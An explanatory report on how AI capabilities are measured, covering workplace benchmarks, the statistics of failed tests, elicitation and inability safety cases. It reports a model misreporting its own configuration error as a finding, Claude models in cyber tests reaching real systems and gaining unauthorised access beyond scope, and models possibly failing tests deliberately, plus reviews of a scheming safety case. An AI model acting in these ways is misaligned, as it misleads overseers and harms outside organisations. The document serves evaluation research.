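The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly. In the first test, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher tried to hand over some of his own tasks, and the models failed all of them.

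A larger test followed in October, when six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements for employees' work, but every result would have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

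In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer model versions. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

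Models that score about the same on an index can still differ in particular fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. An employer whose work is mostly programming would therefore learn more from the software score than from the index.

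Epoch's tasks are a small sample too, and one organisation chose them all. Suppose the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points. With the 11 tasks in the October round, the 95% interval around an average gap of 17 points would run from about −3 to +37. Tasks from other sources can also favour the other model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Both rankings could be right for the work they cover.

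Epoch's task selection also makes a model less likely to pass any of the tasks. Before the October results, Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. With it included, Fable 5.1 would usually have passed one of 12 tasks. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models can do, the results will show no complete successes, even if models take over much more work.

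### Benchmarks built from paid work

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine sectors chosen for their large contributions to US GDP. But experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work and decided which ones to submit, so no one knows how likely a given piece of work was to be selected.

Kan and colleagues object to choosing fields by their share of GDP. They argue that the strongest models matter most in a few fields and are too expensive for many ordinary tasks, so they left out industries such as real estate. This disagreement is about the target domain, since an economist interested in the whole labour market and an investor interested in chip design need different samples.

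The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval called GDPval-AA, which compares models with one another. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA, over 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of direct comparisons. The rating doesn't show what share of either model's work an employer would accept.

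*Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. The projects include architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a professional's, and the *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

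The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index appeared. The Decoder reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% by July 2026, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The scaffolds had also changed, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

If the 240 projects were a random sample, the 95% interval for Fable 5 would be about 11% to 21%. But a professional had finished every project, so the index leaves out work that freelancers abandoned or couldn't complete. It also provides little evidence about jobs that depend on working with the same colleagues for years.

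### Which studies separate the causes?

Most of these studies changed several conditions at once, compared with a typical benchmark:

| Study | Tasks | Scoring | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's maintainer review | Same | Stricter | Same |
| Hong's tests at Epoch | Different | Stricter | About what a new employee gets |
| *Remote Labor Index* | Different | Stricter | Varies by project |
| AA-Briefcase | Different | Stricter | Scattered over thousands of files |

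Only METR's study isolates one of the causes. The other studies can still show how much the passing standard matters, because evaluators can apply two standards to the same work. In Epoch's October round, the best models met 65% of the requirements, but none of their work was acceptable as it stood. A model can meet most requirements and still fail most tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it meets 90% of them on average but meets all ten only 35% of the time.

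AA-Briefcase, also from Artificial Analysis, comes closest to testing for missing context. Its 91 tasks simulate projects that last several weeks, with information spread over chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, and that no model met even half of the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks. An evaluator could measure how much the scattered information contributed to these results by giving the same models the same tasks with the relevant facts collected on one page.

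A commenter on Hong and colleagues' article cites a breakdown of failures on the freelance projects in the *Remote Labor Index*. About 46% involved work below a professional standard, and about 36% involved incomplete or unusable files. A program could detect many of the unusable files, but judging professional quality usually takes a person. The breakdown doesn't identify the causes of the failures. A poor design, for example, could come from a lack of skill or from not knowing what the client wanted.

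### Matching abilities to jobs

Testing a model on every job would be slow, so some researchers try to predict its performance from underlying abilities. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) draws on 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks. Two language models rated each question's demands on abilities such as planning, language and social understanding, using a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers then used six AI systems' answers to estimate each system's level in eight groups of abilities.

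They also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of job. Each employee chose five important work activities and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. With the default settings, a system's suitability for an activity is

S = θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂ × …

where each θ is the system's level in one ability and each w is that ability's share of the points.

Suppose language gets 75% of the points for an activity and planning gets 25%. A system with level 4 in both abilities has a suitability of 4, and so does a system with level 8 in language and 0.5 in planning, because 8^0.75 × 0.5^0.25 = 4. If the activity requires a planning level of at least 2, the second system will fail despite the equal score. The survey can't reveal such a minimum, because employees rated how important each ability is, not how much of it the work requires.

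Prunty and colleagues present suitability as a way to choose tasks for a trial, not as a probability of success. They would have preferred to rate real workplace tasks on the same scale as the benchmark questions, but adequate collections of tasks don't exist for most jobs. They checked their ability estimates on simulated systems whose abilities they knew, which doesn't test whether systems rated as suitable do better at work. The benchmark questions also contain few high demands, and none reached level 5 on any of the eight scales, so the profiles offer little evidence about the most demanding work.

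### When benchmark results did carry over

Benchmark scores provide some information about performance on real work. In METR's study, newer Claude models generally did better both on the automatic tests and in the maintainers' judgment. On the *Remote Labor Index*, the three new models tested in July 2026 beat every earlier system. At Epoch, models did best on coding and data analysis, which have clear instructions and resemble many benchmark tasks. They did worse on open-ended work.

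This evidence is fairly weak. Newer models are better at most things, so almost any two tests will produce the same ranking of models several generations apart. METR's comparison covers only five models, and none of these studies included enough models to estimate reliably how well benchmark scores predict success on real work.

Comparing models with similar scores is a harder test, and the results are mixed. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were close on Epoch's index and tied on its work tasks, but their successors differed by 17 points in November. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Fable 5 by over 100 points on GDPval-AA and by 146 on AA-Briefcase. This is only one pair of models, and both benchmarks come from the same company, so the agreement may partly reflect shared testing methods.

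Even if a benchmark ranked models reliably, an employer couldn't convert its scores into success rates at work. In METR's study, maintainers would have accepted about 38% of the patches that passed the tests, before any adjustment for strictness. Multiplying a new model's test score by 0.38 would give a rough forecast for those three projects if the new model writes code of similar quality. The difference between GPT-5 and the Claude models shows that the forecast can fail even for models with nearly the same score.

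## What can failed tests show about the absence of a dangerous capability?

Models usually do worse on real work than on benchmarks, so buyers worry that scores are too high, but when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the concern is that the score is too low. Suppose a developer gives a model 40 tasks that resemble steps in a cyberattack, and the model fails every one. Those failures support a much weaker claim than "the model can't help with such attacks."

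A single success is strong evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, however the developer chose the task, unless the model found the answer key or the grader made a mistake. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound on what a model can do. Failures can only put an upper limit on how often the model succeeds, and only for the kind of tasks that the developer sampled.

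This asymmetry can reverse when the test is a stand-in for the real danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that nobody can test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with AI, but an evaluator can test whether a model helps people pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. For tests like this, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an argument by Righetti that a model that fails is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. The exam is much easier than building the weapon, so a failure is more informative than a pass. A developer who wants to argue from failures therefore needs tasks that are either easier than the harmful project or necessary for completing it.

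### The rule of three

Let p be the model's success rate over the whole universe of tasks. The model fails a randomly drawn task with probability 1 − p, and it fails n independent ones with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, an unbroken run of failures would be very unlikely. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which the run would have a probability of only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

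The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tasks, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |

Doctors call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley and advise using 3/n only when there are more than 30 patients.

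The bound is an upper limit on the success rate rather than an estimate of it, and a model that fails all 40 tasks may well have a success rate of zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for a Bayesian analysis whose prior reflects what people already know about the risk. It warns that standard "uninformative" priors can give conflicting results. After 40 failures, for example, a uniform prior gives a 95% upper limit of 7.0%, while the Jeffreys prior, also common, gives a little under 5%. An evaluator who knows that similar models have solved a third of such tasks has good reason to distrust both limits.

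The rule also assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 40 tasks come in eight families of five, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3 and the tasks provide about as much information as 13 independent ones. The bound then rises from 7% to 20%. This figure is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the probability of failing every task. Simple statistical models of families with the same correlation give exact bounds of about 13% to 19%, so 20% is conservative.

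When a model fails every task, its scores are all identical, so they contain no information about how strongly results within a family of tasks are correlated. That correlation has to be estimated from other data, such as other models' results on the same tasks. An evaluator without such data can count each family as a single task. Failing all eight families then gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 31% on the model's success rate.

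Failed tests put no bound on the model's success rate for kinds of task that had no chance of selection. If all 40 tasks involve Linux servers, the model's success rate on Windows servers could be anything from 0% to 100%. A random draw can also miss a kind of task entirely. Suppose Windows tasks make up 5% of the universe and the model always solves them and no others. A random draw of 40 tasks would include no Windows tasks about 13% of the time. The bound of 7% would still be correct, since the model's overall success rate is 5%, but the developer would have missed a kind of attack at which the model always succeeds.

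### When one success is enough

The rule of three limits an average, and harm doesn't always depend on an average. An attacker who can get into a network by any of ten routes needs only one of them. If a model has a 7% chance of success on each route, and the routes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 52%

The same arithmetic applies to ten attempts at one task if the model fails through bad luck rather than a lasting inability. If the routes all depend on the same skill, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance is closer to 7%.

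An evaluator can also apply the reasoning behind the rule of three to U, the chance that at least one route works. Suppose the 40 tasks include four on each route. A round of one attempt at every route fails completely with probability 1 − U, so four rounds all fail with probability (1 − U)^4. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound of 53% for U. The same 40 failures limit the average success rate to 7% but still allow about an even chance that at least one route works.

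Lowering the bound on U to 7% takes 40 tasks on each route, or 400 in total. If the model fails them all, an evaluator might apply the rule to each route separately, get 7% for each, and combine the ten bounds into 52% again. That would be far too pessimistic, because it assumes that all ten rates are at their upper limits at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds makes the result more pessimistic than the intended 5% level.

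When success by any one route is enough, the evaluator should cover as many different routes as possible and then put extra effort into the ones where the model comes closest to succeeding. More tasks on a route the model clearly can't manage would lower its average score without making the other routes any safer. The evaluator can also search for a success using whichever tasks seem most promising. A success found this way is as good as any other, but failures in this search don't give a bound, because the tasks are not a random sample.

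### When every step has to work

Many harmful projects fail if any one step fails. A model that succeeds at each of ten independent steps 80% of the time will complete the whole project only 11% of the time. If a model always completes nine of the steps and never the tenth, it averages 90% across the steps but never finishes the project, so the high average overstates the danger.

When a dangerous task is a chain of necessary steps, the evaluator should find the step that the model is worst at and test it heavily. If the model fails all forty random versions of that step, the upper bound on its success rate for the whole chain is 7% per attempt, however good it is at the other steps. This bound doesn't hold if there is a way around the step or if a human accomplice can do it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) recommends starting from a graph of how the relevant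 capabilities depend on one another. The graph can show which capabilities an attacker must have and which are only alternatives.

Retries also weaken the argument. If the model can attempt each step three times without penalty, a success rate of 80% per attempt becomes 99.2% per step and 92% for the chain of ten. The strength of the argument therefore depends on whether a failed step alerts the defenders or lets the attacker try again.

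The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on chains of this kind in two simulated networks. One requires a 32-step attack on a company, and the other requires a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. AISI tested seven models, the latest from February 2026, and the best single run completed 22 steps.

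On those results, a developer could have argued that no model could complete the attack, but the argument would have been out of date within months. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both attacks from start to finish.

### Scores near a threshold

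Models rarely fail everything, so a developer more often has to decide whether a score is safely below a capability threshold. Robert Brennan and Michael Kane devised an index in 1977 for how well a test supports this kind of decision. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the formula, in which λ is the threshold and μ is the average score over all models and tasks:

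Φ(λ) = (σ²(model) + (μ − λ)²) / (σ²(model) + (μ − λ)² + absolute error variance)

Φ(λ) can be derived by supposing that every model takes two tests, each with its own random draw of tasks. For each model, the difference between one score and the threshold λ is multiplied by the same difference for the other score. The product is positive if both scores fall on the same side of the threshold, and large if both are also far from it. Its average over models is σ²(model) + (μ − λ)². If the second test always gave the same scores as the first, the average would be larger by the absolute error variance. Φ(λ) is the first average divided by the second, so it measures how close the tests come to perfect agreement.

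The 50-task benchmark from the worked example on generalizability theory had a mean of 0.67, a model component of 0.010 and an absolute error variance of 0.0042. For a threshold of 0.50, Φ(λ) is 0.0389/0.0431 ≈ 0.90. For a threshold at the mean, it drops to 0.70, which is the ordinary dependability coefficient Φ. The test is equally precise in both cases, but Φ(λ) is higher at 0.50 because most models score far from that threshold, which makes most decisions easy.

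But a high Φ(λ) doesn't show that the benchmark can reliably classify a model near the threshold. Suppose a model scores 0.44 on this benchmark. The absolute standard error is 0.065, so the score is less than one standard error below the threshold of 0.50. A model with a true success rate of 0.50 would score this low about one time in five. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.44 + 1.645 × 0.065 ≈ 0.55, so we can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

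To rule out the capability, the developer would need either a score below about 0.39 or more tasks. With 200 independent tasks, the standard error is 0.032, so the upper bound for a score of 0.44 is 0.49, just under the 0.50 threshold. If those tasks came in 40 families of five, the standard error would be 0.056 and the upper bound would be above the threshold.

Brennan also describes Kane's *error-tolerance ratio*, which divides the standard error by the error that is acceptable for a decision. For decisions about a threshold, this tolerance is the typical distance between true values and the threshold. In a study of 40 people's systolic blood pressure, the error for a threshold of 120 was 29% of the tolerance with two laboratory readings and 92% with two home readings, because home readings varied much more. For the single model that scored 0.44, the estimated distance to the threshold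 is 0.06 and the error is 0.065, a ratio of 108%.

### Forecasting rare outcomes

Some harms are serious even if they happen once in a million requests. An evaluator using the rule of three would need about three million failures in a row to bound a rate at one in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to bound such rates with far fewer prompts by measuring how close each prompt comes to producing the harmful behaviour.

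They estimate the probability p that a prompt produces the behaviour, which can be tiny but still above zero. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and look at how the highest scores thin out. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer prompts. On this line, −ln p for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which it halves:

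| Number of prompts | −ln p for the riskiest | p for the riskiest | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.005% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% | Forecast |

The riskiest of 1,000 prompts almost always gets a harmless answer, so an ordinary test would probably find no harmful ones. Extending the line still suggests that one prompt in 100,000 may get a harmful answer more than a quarter of the time.

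In the main experiments, Jones and colleagues asked Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of the behaviour for any single prompt among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts produces the behaviour, using the calculation for the ten routes but with a different probability for each prompt.

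The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts after release, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the method on deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Forecasts for a model that answers billions of requests would require extrapolating much further.

Later tests have been less favourable. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

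They identify rare kinds of prompt as one cause. In another of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts had been optimised by an algorithm to extract a password. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line is then fitted only to common prompts, but the worst case comes from a kind that the test never included. The Windows tasks had the same problem, and fitting the line better can't solve it if the scores on common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tuned the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast, which cut the squared error in the password experiment by a factor of about 60. They caution that a model trained against a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer.

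Testing a prompt only once can also miss a rare response to it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 random samples per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27%.

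Taking 10,000 samples for every request uses a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, they count that answer as a hundredth of an occurrence. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights and an AI judge that recognises harm.

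The estimates depend heavily on wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was less than one in a million, but a paraphrase raised it to 19%. Angell and colleagues still accurately predicted the worst case on unseen prompts from 30% of a set of 7,725 paraphrases. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request appeared in both parts. The result shows that the method can predict the effect of new wordings, which is easier than predicting the effect of new kinds of request. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also found that estimates of extreme resource use varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

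Most of this research estimates how often a model will do something it can already do. An evaluator could apply the same methods to capabilities by running each task many times and using the model's success rate as the score. But if the model never succeeds at any task, the evaluator has no probabilities to extrapolate and would need some other measure of how close the model came to succeeding.

### Weak elicitation

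These bounds describe the model as the evaluator ran it. A user with a better prompt, better tools or a larger budget may get better performance from it. Evaluators call the effort to reach a model's best performance *elicitation*, and weak elicitation biases every task's result downward.

In AISI's tests on narrow cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens per task. Suppose a model can solve only tasks that need such large budgets, and a developer tests it on 400 random tasks with a smaller budget. The model fails them all, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75% on its success rate, although it would solve 8% with a larger budget. With 4,000 tasks, the bound would be 0.075%, even further below 8%.

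McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect on several benchmarks by raising the budget from its usual level and letting models submit repeated answers.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
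| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The usual budget was nearly large enough on some benchmarks and far too small on others. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain differed greatly between models. On those problems, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than the newer ones, so a budget large enough for last year's models may be too small for this year's.

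The gains also depend on feedback about whether each answer is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, they were 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. In both cases, a task counted as solved if any submitted answer was right. This rule makes sense for cyberattacks, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but it is too generous for a user who can't tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

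Other weaknesses in the setup can add up. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 27 points, though with just 15 tasks per scaffold. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, illustrates how several modest handicaps could lead to a claim that "AI can't do X". In its example, a weaker scaffold leaves 53% of performance, a lack of tools leaves 69% of that, and all the handicaps together leave about 12%. The example treats the handicaps as independent and sometimes switches to an older model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of elicitation.

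*Safety Cases* (2024) warns that advanced systems might also fail tests deliberately to hide their abilities, and suggests checking whether a little fine-tuning is enough to make a model succeed at tasks it had failed.

One reply is that an evaluator can sample elicitation like any other facet, so it needn't be a hidden bias. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) treats scaffolds for coding agents as random draws, as Hardy and colleagues do for a wider range of agents. A developer could treat token budgets the same way.

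Averaging results over a sample of current scaffolds works well for estimating what a typical user would achieve, but the error bars don't cover scaffolds invented later. The average is also the wrong target if one capable attacker is enough to cause harm. Suppose a developer tests five scaffolds that are a random sample of those that users will try, and that no two scaffolds perform equally well. The chance that the next user's scaffold beats all five is 1/6. The chance that at least one of the next 100 does is 100/105, or about 95%.

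A developer can also plot the score against the token budget, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test has not found the model's limit. On AISI's set of 71 hacking challenges, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt. A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but it may only mean that the scaffold makes poor use of extra tokens.

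## When does the choice of tasks mislead a safety case?

In the part of a safety case called an *inability argument*, developers argue that a model couldn't do serious harm even without safeguards. They infer this from the model's low scores on a limited set of tasks, and a poor choice of tasks can invalidate several steps of that inference.

### From threat model to conclusion

*Safety Cases* set out the argument in early 2024. A developer lists the ways someone could use the model to cause a disaster. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, then designs safe *proxy tasks*, chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't carry out the harmful plans either. The developer has to show that the model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning, that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability, and that the model won't acquire it later. The developer also has to show that the red team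 is about as good as real attackers at finding dangerous plans.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument in detail for cyberattacks. In its example, the threat is a technical non-expert using the model to attack critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string of text from a target system.

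| Link | Example | Does it depend on the choice of tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A non-expert attacks infrastructure with the model's help | No, but the developer chooses which threats to consider |
| Steps needed for harm | Finding a weakness and exploiting it | No, it depends on knowledge of attacks |
| Proxy tasks | Capture-the-flag challenges for each step | Yes |
| Scores | The share of challenges solved | Yes |
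| Threshold | The score of a cybersecurity apprentice | Yes |
| Conclusion | The model can't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level | Yes, through the three links above it |

Goemans and colleagues treat the adequacy of the proxy tasks as a separate claim that needs support from experts or experiments. They note that this claim could be false if commercial pressure leads evaluators to pick tasks that the model does badly.

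The threshold depends on the choice of tasks because it comes from people's scores on the same challenges. Suppose half of the challenges involve graphical programs, and the model solves 10% of these while an apprentice solves 60%. The other half use only text commands, and the model solves 70% of these while the apprentice solves 50%. Overall, the model scores 40% and the apprentice 55%, so the model seems below the threshold. But if 90% of the steps in real attacks use text commands, the model would succeed at 64% of all steps and the apprentice at 51%.

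### What happened to the templates

Another early sketch, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), divides the inability claim into several capability "red lines" and requires evidence that the system crosses none of them. In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for a particular model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

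Six outside reviewers spent about three months on this case. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, praise it as unusually explicit but find its evidence thin. They judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model doesn't reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks them in deployment. Most of the doubt is therefore about extrapolating from those tasks to deployment.

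The reviewers also questioned whether the steps DeepMind had tested were necessary for harm. In July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any attempt at stealth. If harm can happen without a step, a model's failure at that step is no evidence of safety, however well the evaluator sampled the tasks.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) reworked DeepMind's safety case to rely mainly on safeguards instead of an inability argument. It lists objections that would defeat an inability argument on its own, and finds strong reasons to remove the inability branch altogether. The 2024 templates still describe well what an inability argument has to prove, but it has become much harder to find a leading model for which anyone can prove it.

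### Biology: exams and laboratory work

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a 2026 post for METR. The developer of such a model can't argue that the model lacks the knowledge, so it has to argue that knowledge isn't enough because a beginner also has to carry out the work by hand.

The post's author helped test this in a randomized trial with the research group Active Site. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a series of laboratory tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

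*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the group with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. With 153 participants, these percentages correspond to four of 77 people and five of 76. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

This result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI on the completion rate runs from −9 to +6 percentage points, and a gain of six points would almost double it. Nearly everyone failed in both groups, so the main measure had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit.

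The results on smaller parts of the work point the other way. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with AI had more success on 16 of 17 measures. If the measures were independent and AI made no difference, the AI group would lead on at least 16 of them in about one trial in 7,000. But the same 153 people produced all 17 results, so a few talented participants in one group could have raised many of that group's results at once. The researchers' model, which estimates progress through the intermediate steps of each task, gave probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI had helped.

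AI made a clearer difference to work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. A developer who treated the exam or the computer tasks as a measure of laboratory help would probably have overestimated the danger from mid-2025 models, which is an error on the side of caution in an inability argument.

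The laboratory trial could lead a safety case to understate the risk. Its participants were beginners, so it didn't measure how much AI would help someone who already has the manual skills. It also tested models that are now more than a year old. In an October 2026 reply, reprinted in full in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". He gave this as a reason for the strong biological safeguards on Anthropic's models, which means the company no longer relies only on the models' inability to cause harm.

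### Cyber: isolated challenges and simulated networks

A capture-the-flag challenge usually tests one or two skills on a target designed to be solvable. A simulated network tests whether the model can combine many skills in the right order, so a model can do well on isolated challenges and still be unable to finish an attack.

Until a version of Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, developers could concede that even the strongest models had the individual skills and still defend an inability argument by pointing to the models' failure on the network.

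In 2026, several tests on simulated networks turned out to be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

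Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

These incidents are relevant to capability as well as behaviour. They are successes on tasks that no evaluator had written, and a program that checks only for the flag would miss them. But they can't be used to estimate how often a model would succeed against a well-defended target, because nobody chose these systems to represent a wider set of targets.

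Anthropic's search for the incidents also had a sampling problem. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It had missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which included the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Even a careful reading of every transcript in the first scan could not have shown that there were only three incidents, because the sampling frame was incomplete.

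### AI research: when the tests run out

Developers also try to show that a model can't automate AI research, because automation could make AI progress too fast for safety work to keep up. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or any less capable Anthropic model was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

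In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, many of them related to research, to quickly find an upper bound on the model's capabilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not set an upper bound. METR said that doing so by testing alone would require more hard tasks.

METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It drew on three other kinds of evidence:

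- The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.
- Its results were roughly in line with the trend from earlier models.
- Anthropic shared a small amount of further information that supported this reading.

The trend across earlier models is a reasonable basis for a judgement, but it's a different kind of argument from a failed test. A trend predicts what the next model will probably do and can't rule out a jump in capability. In this case it also has some of the same weaknesses as the tests, because earlier models' capabilities were measured on tasks too.

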